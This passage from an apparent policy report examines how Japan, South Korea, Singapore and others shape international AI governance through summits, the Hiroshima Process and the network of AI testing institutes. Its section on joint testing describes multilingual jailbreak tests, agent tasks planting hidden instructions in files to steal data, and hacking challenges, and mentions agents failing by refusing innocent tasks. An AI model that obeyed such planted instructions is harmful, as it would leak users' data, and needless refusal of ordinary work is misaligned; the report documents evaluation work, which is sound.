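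China's absence limits what the process can achieve. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, warned a Tokyo audience in June 2026 that openness to AI needs global rules that include China (Taira, 2026, *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*). Japan's government had chosen to build its rules with friendly countries first. That made agreement quicker, but no Chinese developer has filed a report.

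### Japan's part in the G7's work on AI safety

CEPA wrote in 2026 that Japan "leads a G7 AI Safety project" but did not name the project. The description best fits the Hiroshima Process, which Japan founded and still promotes. If so, the project consists of the principles, the code, the company reports and the Friends Group, and does not involve joint testing of frontier models.

A different member, France, led the G7's newer work on frontier AI in 2026. It chaired an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October and issued a statement on the outcome. Akinai reports that the ministers wanted members to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about incidents. They discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign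 affairs, but did not decide to create one.

Japanese minister Hisayuki Fujii offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing, to spread the G7's values through the Friends Group, and to develop trustworthy AI with partners, including poorer countries. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for financial services, said in Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026) that the G7 finance ministers' group would discuss how banks should decide which weaknesses to fix first if AI finds many at once.

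Japan still gained something from the October meeting. The statement names the Hiroshima Process as a foundation for closer cooperation and lists its reporting framework among the existing schemes the G7 could use. Akinai notes that governments would have had to compete again over the design and leadership of a new international body, whereas Japan can bring a framework it already runs. This is agenda setting in Nye's sense, because other governments were still starting from Japan's documents three years after its presidency.

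The Japanese government openly wants this role. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the country to taking the lead in developing international AI governance. The plan also aims to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world, which helps to explain why the government prefers voluntary reports to binding duties. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes Japan's policy as a "soft-law approach" that favours innovation and rules that work across borders.

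Japan's institute supports this policy with practical guides on evaluation, red-teaming, data quality, responding to AI incidents and how a company can appoint a chief AI officer. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) also offers a map of safety activities and terms that it hopes other countries will use. It coordinates 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies, which gives it wide reach within the government but probably makes it slow to take a controversial position.

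Japan's commitment to international rules came into question in November. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online, warned of cyber-attacks and loss of control, and repeated that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). But Japan did not sign the closing document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German-language site about Japan. A single news site is thin evidence, but if the report is right, other governments could reasonably ask why they should join Japan's framework when Japan stays out of theirs.

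### South Korea's bid for third place

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. The government is trying to get there by building an industry. It has planned a fund of 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion) for strategic technologies and supports companies such as LG and Naver in developing their own models.

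Whether a country ranks third depends heavily on who compiles the ranking and what they measure. Tran cites a ranking that already places South Korea third globally for "Innovation and Integration", which is one category among several. A country can be third in patents or chip production and much lower in the capability of its models. Even a country that is undisputedly third could be far behind the top two.

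If the plan succeeds, South Korea may no longer be an AI middle power as Schwab and colleagues define the term. A Korean company that trained a model above their threshold would be a frontier developer, and the government could then regulate the creation of frontier models at home, which is a kind of influence no safety institute can provide. The best-funded part of Korean AI policy would therefore be an attempt to gain hard power, which might bring standing as a by-product.

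The institute's own international work has been modest. On 8 and 9 October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute, attended by 30 people. According to Akinai's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), the Korean team presented its policy research, model evaluations and multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with images or sound as well as text. The institute's staff also contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus. These activities show that neighbouring experts regard the Korean testers as colleagues, but they do not show that any government or developer changed its plans after hearing from them.

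The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 because a large machine-learning conference was there at the time, so the location is weaker evidence of South Korea's standing than it might seem. The UK AI Security Institute highlighted papers on open questions in evaluation that member institutes from Singapore, Canada and France had published around the time of the meeting.

Membership of the right group can matter more than technical skill. France invited South Korea to the G7 ministers' meeting in October, but only for the session on protecting young people online. The G7 and the OECD discussed the security of frontier AI without South Korea, although it has a safety institute and AI developers and makes a large share of the world's memory chips. G7 membership does not depend on the quality of a country's AI evaluations, so a better institute would not have got South Korea into that discussion.

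The institute's work could also conflict with the national goal. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory that also develops AI. If it found a serious flaw in a government-funded Korean model, publishing the finding would help its reputation abroad but hurt the campaign for third place. Its reports on Korean models will therefore be the best evidence of how independent it is.

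### Neutrality and dependence on the United States

All three countries depend on the United States for security and for the chips that train and run AI models. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with Washington and host American troops. Singapore has no such treaty, but it lets American forces use its bases. American companies run many of the country's data centres.

Washington has used access to chips to reward its allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Tran counts South Korea's place in the top tier as a success for its diplomacy. Japan was also in the top tier, but Singapore was in the middle one, which limited imports. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The episode still suggests that a neutral country could face limits on the American chips it needs, and that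 the terms can change quickly.

South Korea is under pressure from both China and the United States. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while its factories there needed American permission to keep receiving American equipment. In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw that permission. Tran argues that South Korea gains bargaining power by delaying firm commitments, since each power would lose if South Korea sided with the other. This is plausible for trade, but South Korea has used that power to protect its factories. Because it needs Washington's permission to supply them, the government has a strong reason to avoid a dispute over the safety of an American model.

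Japan's AI plan warns against relying too much on any one country or company, and proposes to make Japan indispensable in semiconductors, equipment and materials. But Japan is not trying to be neutral. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported in November on a joint effort with its allies on AI supply chain security, and the Hiroshima Process openly promotes the values of the G7. Japan's strategy of promoting a norm does not require equal distance from Washington and Beijing, but siding with its allies means Japan can hardly act as a broker between them.

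How neutral Singapore has to be depends on what it offers. To host a conference, it only needs both sides to be willing to come. Even Huawei, which has been under American export restrictions since 2019, has come, and its staff contributed to the same document as OpenAI's. Singapore needs neutrality even less when it publishes testing methods, because a laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco can check whether the methods work. Norway's seismic data was useful for the same reason, even though Norway was in NATO.

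Singapore's dependence on American chips would matter most if it tried to vouch for American AI to China, or for Chinese AI to the United States. China would have to believe that Singapore would not soften a finding about an American model to protect its chip supply. Singapore could reduce China's doubts by letting Chinese experts check its evidence, but some would remain as long as Washington decided how many chips Singapore could buy.

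Even as a host, Singapore depends on the United States and China to let their people attend. If Washington told American developers to stop working on joint documents with Huawei, Singapore would have no way to make them continue.

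## What have countries gained by hosting AI summits?

Singapore brings researchers together as individuals, so nobody at its conferences has to speak for a government. The AI summits that Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted since 2023 are much more public, and are meant for presidents, ministers and the heads of AI companies. The host chooses most of the guests, sets the theme and leads the drafting of the final statement. Britain started the summits to deal with the most serious risks of advanced AI, but each later host moved the subject closer to its own interests.

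| Summit | Host's theme | Who came | Who endorsed the main text | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU | Both endorsed it |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders and ministers, mostly online | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Only the United States signed |
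| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": investment, jobs, energy, access to AI | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on the first list | Only China signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": development and shared benefits | Heads of state, technology executives and large crowds | 88 countries and organisations at the close, 91 on a later count | Both endorsed it |

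### Bletchley Park

A week before the first summit, Chatham House (2023) considered whether Britain could have a "London effect" on AI to match the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU's market. In *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, it thought Britain would have to rely, at least at first, on bringing others together and setting an example. Britain was also trying to act as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the large technology companies.

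Britain's boldest decision in planning the summit was to invite China. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the American and Chinese governments both acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia agreed to the same text. The governments promised no specific rules and remained free to choose policies that suited their own circumstances. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called China's inclusion a boon and said that Britain had created a dialogue that rose above commercial and strategic rivalry, at least in the short term.

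China was not part of the smaller session on testing that Britain held the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This choice of guests had a lasting effect, as the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, and most of them went on to found the institutes' Network.

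A host also gets to describe what happened. In the testing statement, governments and companies recognised the importance of working together on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after release. The companies' firmest promise, to support independent testing of their next models, is in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which Britain issued in its own name. A week later, ministers told Parliament that participants had reached "a joint agreement" on testing and that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

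The companies mostly did what Britain said they had agreed to do. The UK institute began testing unreleased models within months, and the first reported refusal to provide a major model for testing came almost three years later. Some participants wanted to go further by turning voluntary commitments into law, or by making developers prove that certain models were safe before releasing them. They agreed to return to these ideas in Seoul and Paris, but the Paris statement includes neither.

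### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain. Most of the meetings took place online, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The hosts kept safety on the agenda but gave innovation and inclusivity equal prominence, which suited South Korea's aim of building an AI industry.

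*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the three texts that governments agreed. China signed none of them, although it had endorsed the Bletchley text. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, China did not rule out taking part in future.

The summit's main achievement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung. Four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. In extreme cases, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to publish safety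 frameworks covering these points before the Paris summit.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists no framework for Mistral, France's leading developer, which therefore missed the deadline set by the summit France hosted.

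The Seoul summit seems to have spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which served as models for the commitments, and the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Some of the nine might have done so anyway, but a public promise with a deadline gave them a reason to finish.

The frameworks are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important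 steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their word. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight include conditions for halting development. Several companies had therefore published frameworks that left out something they had promised in Seoul to include.

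Lawmakers have since made some of this compulsory. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the AI Office. This is probably the closest a summit has come to changing what developers must do. But METR had proposed the idea in 2023, before any summit, and only governments with legal power over the developers could make it compulsory. South Korea and Britain can claim to have helped a norm spread early on.

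The governments kept their main promise less well than the companies kept theirs. In Seoul, ministers planned to work with developers on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

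### Paris

France wanted to use its summit to present itself as Europe's leader in AI and to attract investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how President Emmanuel Macron replaced the emphasis on safety with optimism about adoption, and used his speech to advertise France's nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres. He secured promises of more than €109 billion in investment over the following years. Not all of this can be credited to hosting, since some investors might have chosen France anyway, but the summit gave them a reason to announce their plans together.

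The host prepared for the summit with India, its co-chair. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, seven technology companies and other organisations met for seven months to look for agreement on AI governance. The resulting statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI dealt with digital divides, jobs, energy use and open models. It commended the safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul but added little to it.

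France also helped create Current AI, a foundation to support AI projects in the public interest. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) lists Google and Salesforce among the foundation's backers. Other plans included a joint observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on jobs. These projects gave governments with no frontier models to test a reason to take part.

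Inviting more than 1,000 people made the summit more visible but agreement harder. It also let guests promote their own views. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his speech to warn that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He left before Macron's closing address. DW reports that Macron used it to defend rules as a way to make AI trustworthy. CSIS noted that news coverage was mostly about the two countries that refused to sign the statement.

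### The British and American refusals

The United States never formally gave its reasons for not signing the statement, as the British legal magazine Law Gazette pointed out. CSIS reported that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral governance and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance's speech fits that account. The signatories included China, India and every G7 member except Britain and the United States (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

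Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

This explanation was plausible, since a country that cared about safety had grounds to be disappointed. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it thought the text too vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

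But Britain did not convince observers that this was its real reason. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons made a similar point about refusing without a clear explanation. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision, but partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, which was the motive Downing Street had denied. Days later, the UK institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, which further weakened Britain's case.

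Later events suggest that the damage was smaller than critics had predicted. Within eighteen months, Anthropic had given the UK institute early access to Mythos, and Australia and Germany had agreed to work more closely with the institute. Developers and foreign testers evidently cared more about its skill than about Britain's missing signature on the Paris agreement. Britain did lose some of its claim to lead the diplomacy. It had started the summits as a go-between for Washington, Beijing and Brussels, but in Paris it and Washington alone stayed out of an agreement that Beijing and Brussels had joined.

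### New Delhi

India was the first country in the Global South to host an AI summit, and it had spent several years preparing. It hosted the G20 summit in 2023 and chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that supports research and practical projects, then co-chaired the Paris AI summit. In New Delhi, it moved the theme further towards how poorer countries could benefit from AI.

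By drafting a summit's declaration, a host can get other governments to endorse its language. Before the AI Impact Summit, EU governments received a revised draft in a Council of the EU paper, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft still had a blank for the number of countries, but its preamble already began with an Indian principle, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The final version, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), opens with the same principle. Dozens of governments with very different views on AI endorsed the declaration.

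The declaration has seven pillars, which India called "chakras". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists skills, scientific research, economic growth and wider access to AI resources among them. Trustworthy AI is one of the seven, whereas the Bletchley summit was entirely about the safety of frontier models.

India's diplomatic success was to win over the countries that had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and the EU all adopted the New Delhi declaration. The number of endorsers varies with the date and method of counting. At the close of the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).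 Soon afterwards, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 countries and organisations.

A long list of signatories can mean that the host was persuasive or that the text required very little. Both were probably true in New Delhi. Vikaspedia says the declaration emphasises respect for national sovereignty, among other things. That would have made it easier for Washington to accept than the Paris text, which stressed multilateral governance. Governments can also sign a statement in favour of skills and economic growth without changing their policies.

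India also gained money and attention. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment at $200 billion and described New Delhi as the capital of the global AI debate for five days. As in France, the investment announcements came from companies that wanted to be in a large market. A smaller country could copy India's theme and still attract far less money.

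### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting product of the summits is a scientific report that Britain funded at the start but does not write. At Bletchley, the countries agreed to support what the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) called an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain's science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it.

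Bengio leads a group of academics who draft the report, and an international panel advises them. Under the plan agreed at Bletchley, participating countries would send their own representatives to the panel. Governments can comment on the report through the people they choose, but they do not write it. This makes the report more credible to readers who suspect Britain or any other government of bias, but it also makes it easier for ministers to ignore a conclusion than if they had approved it.

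An interim edition came out for the Seoul summit and the first full report a week before Paris, with more than a hundred contributors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in the month of the New Delhi summit. The reports continued while the summits changed theme and Britain changed government. The latest edition draws on the safety frameworks that companies such as Amazon, Naver and G42 published after Seoul, and on outside studies of whether companies keep their voluntary commitments.

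It is harder to show that governments use the report. In one of the Seoul texts, ten countries and the EU affirmed their intention to use assessments like it "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU resolved to work together on further editions. These are statements of intent from 2024, and the words "where appropriate" let each government decide when the report matters. It would be much stronger evidence if a government tightened a rule or paid for a new test because of something it had read in the report. Officials may also use the report to learn about a subject, which would be valuable but leave little public evidence.

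Britain therefore made a modest gain. It put the capabilities and dangers of frontier AI on the agenda and created a respected way to assess them every year or so. But the report owes much of its authority to its independence from Britain, so Britain gets little of the prestige for commissioning it. Bengio was prominent at the side events of the Paris summit, where Britain's refusal damaged its reputation.

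### The UN scientific panel

The report now has a counterpart with a much wider mandate, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN member states agreed to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The signatories in Paris repeated that commitment. The General Assembly set up the panel by resolution in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

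The UN panel and the report both use independent scientists to inform governments, but their authority comes from different sources. Britain created the report with the fewer than thirty countries it had invited to Bletchley, while the panel answers to an assembly in which every country has a vote. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that power over AI was in the hands of a few and presented the United Nations as an inclusive platform. Governments that had no say in choosing Bengio or his writers may well find the UN's claim to authority more persuasive.

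The report's advantages over the UN panel are its narrower subject and its head start, since it had published an interim and a full edition before the panel existed. In 2023 Chatham House thought that Britain's work might lead to a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but noted that critics found the IPCC slow. That would be a serious fault in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

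The report could cover frontier risks while the UN panel covers AI's wider effects. The Paris signatories asked for this kind of coordination when they called for existing efforts to complement one another without duplication. But if governments come to rely mainly on the UN panel, Britain will lose its special connection with the kind of assessment it showed was possible.

### Does the influence last?

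The summit series that Britain started has done well by the criteria Chatham House set before Bletchley: momentum beyond the first event, another country willing to host, and a larger role for countries without advanced AI industries. Three more countries have since hosted summits, and hosts are lined up until 2028.

The summits have continued, but their agenda has lasted less well. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue that informal organisation, host-driven agendas and a makeshift secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. They want a durable secretariat, agendas coordinated from one summit to the next, and separate technical meetings so that work on frontier AI continues whatever the public theme. Bengio is one of the 14 authors and has an interest in protecting that work, but the fate of the Seoul thresholds supports their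 argument. Nobody was responsible for finishing the proposals once South Korea's turn as host ended and France wanted to focus on other topics.

The Hiroshima Process outlasted Japan's G7 presidency because the OECD ran a reporting scheme and Japan kept recruiting supporters. To get the same result, a summit host needs to leave behind a body with staff, money and a task. Britain did so twice, with its institute and the report, and has had the most lasting influence of the four hosts. France left a foundation and several observatories, which are too new or too little known to judge. South Korea shares the credit for the company commitments, but otherwise the evidence so far is mostly that it and India gained attention and goodwill.

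Some governments doubted whether the summits were worth continuing. After the Paris summit, European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the series and focusing on existing commitments such as the UN panel. Britain has also turned to the G20, where it hopes to use its presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The government had arranged the funding before going to New Delhi (Swiss government, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026), where President Guy Parmelin announced the plan (Swiss government, *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi*, 2026). The business association digitalswitzerland expects hosting to strengthen the country's position in the global debate (*Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*). Swiss officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity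 and neutrality, according to ThePrint (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

Swiss President Parmelin wants to focus on international law and rules that most countries can accept. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. This is more ambitious than attracting investment, and the United States has already refused to sign one text that relied heavily on multilateral governance.

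Switzerland plans to maintain continuity by preparing its summit with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. France and India worked together in a similar way before the Paris summit, and the Paris theme of wider access to AI carried over to New Delhi.

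## What do the institutes' network and partnerships do, and who shapes them?

The summits also led governments to link their AI testing bodies. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes. The network brings together testing bodies rather than heads of government, and mainly produces joint testing exercises and advice on how to evaluate AI models. Its records therefore give some idea of how much influence a middle power gains from technical work when the United States is also a member.

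### Founding and membership

Signing the Seoul statement did not guarantee a place in the network. Germany and Italy signed and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government announced Kenya as the final member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, so Fox and Leicht treated two signatories as members when they complained that these were the only members without institutes. No Chinese body is a member, although *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) discussed whether to include any.

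The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The wording commits members to little, since they only "plan to" work towards common testing practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate".

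The Network had no voting rules. According to CSIS, members worked by consensus or opted in to the projects they liked. Members can't outvote one another or make one another take part, so influence tends to go to whoever volunteers to do the work. CSIS wanted to formalise this by giving more say to members that contributed more, and expected the United States and Britain to lead as a result. Microsoft, whose models the institutes test, funded the CSIS paper. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argued for a secretariat to align research, standardise evaluations and manage admissions. The members have since chosen a lighter arrangement, with one of them acting as coordinator.

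### The joint testing exercises

| Published | Led by | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | Reading scores from 73.3 to 82.7, depending on the team |
| February and June 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Acceptable responses averaged 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other |
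| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (cyber) | Unnamed models acting as agents | Leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking challenges | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for leaks and fraud |

The first exercise tested whether different institutes would get the same result from the same model. American, British and Singaporean teams ran public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, and met weekly to discuss them. On school maths problems, Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, while the Americans got 96.4%. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to differences in how the teams' software extracted the model's answers and how much text they let the model write. After the teams debugged their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

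The reading test produced a larger gap, which came from defensible choices by the three teams rather than a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

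*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language at the institutes judged whether the responses were acceptable. For both models tested, results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreak protections were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

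The exercise also tested whether a language model could replace the human judges. Its verdicts differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, the model being tested was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The language model judge accepted this response because it included a warning, but the human judge rejected it because it still helped with the request.

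National law also complicated the judging. Canada's testers noted that one copyright prompt involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The third exercise shifted from testing models' answers to testing their actions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore's strand gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. A third kind was innocent but easy to do unsafely, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

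The larger model passed about 46% of these tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly, so these figures don't measure danger alone. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it. Canada's testers therefore expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Small differences between languages mean little because there were so few tasks and only a single run.

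Britain's strand examined how to test models' hacking skills. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on capture-the-flag challenges, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. Doubling the models' token allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens. A more lasting finding was that testers' mistakes can look like a model's weakness. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One prompt named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts at that task to fail.

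All three exercises mainly aimed to improve methods, and the last two did not disclose which model got which result. This makes cooperation easier, since no government has to criticise another country's company. France's institute, for example, could help test a French developer's model. But it also makes the results less useful to the public. In Kiswahili, the two models in the second exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but a Kenyan ministry choosing between them could not tell from the report which was safer.

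Developers have at least noticed the work. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, cites joint testing led by Singapore when it discusses how safeguards can weaken outside English. The citation is good evidence of Singapore's standing, but showing influence would take more, such as a company retraining a model because of the findings.

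### The Network drops "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the US centre hosted the members in San Diego, where they confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the Network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, cited a draft document that attributed the new name to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes it to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

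The new name describes the joint exercises better than the old one, since they had been about measurement from the start. The network's stated purpose changed more than the exercises did. In 2024 the members wrote about minimising harm and including countries "at all levels of development". The British announcement of the new name emphasised public trust, adoption and jobs, and did not mention inclusion as an area of work.

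No public account identifies who proposed the Network's new name. Washington may have demanded it, since the Trump administration had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that centre hosted the meeting. But Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name even earlier. Other members may have accepted the new name because it gave the United States one less reason to leave.

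In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Most are good laboratory practice: deciding what an evaluation is for, recording the method so that others can repeat it, checking the results for faults, stating the uncertainty and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. The point most closely connected to Singapore's exercises is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

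They left five questions open:

- whether evaluators need a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as models

### Who wrote the guidance?

In July 2026 the Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, and it covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's responses. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep records that help to find errors. The subject is awkward for the Network because its own exercise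 on agents had found that machine judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The Network acknowledges in the guidance that automated evaluation has limitations.

The guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US centre on automated benchmark evaluations. Middle powers wrote separately about the questions that the members had not settled:

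- Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole systems because people meet AI through applications.
- Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness. Canada's institute would still withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.
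- France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, then to begin with quick tests and go deeper only if those find something.

The Canadian department also lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as a contributor to the series.

This division of work suggests that the United States had the most influence on what the members agreed, while the middle powers had more freedom to shape the questions still open. Writing about those questions early could help a country influence the next consensus. The members plan to work next on practices for common problems in evaluation, with particular attention to agents. If the next guidance adopts Singapore's approach to testing whole systems, that would be better evidence of the country's influence than the blog post.

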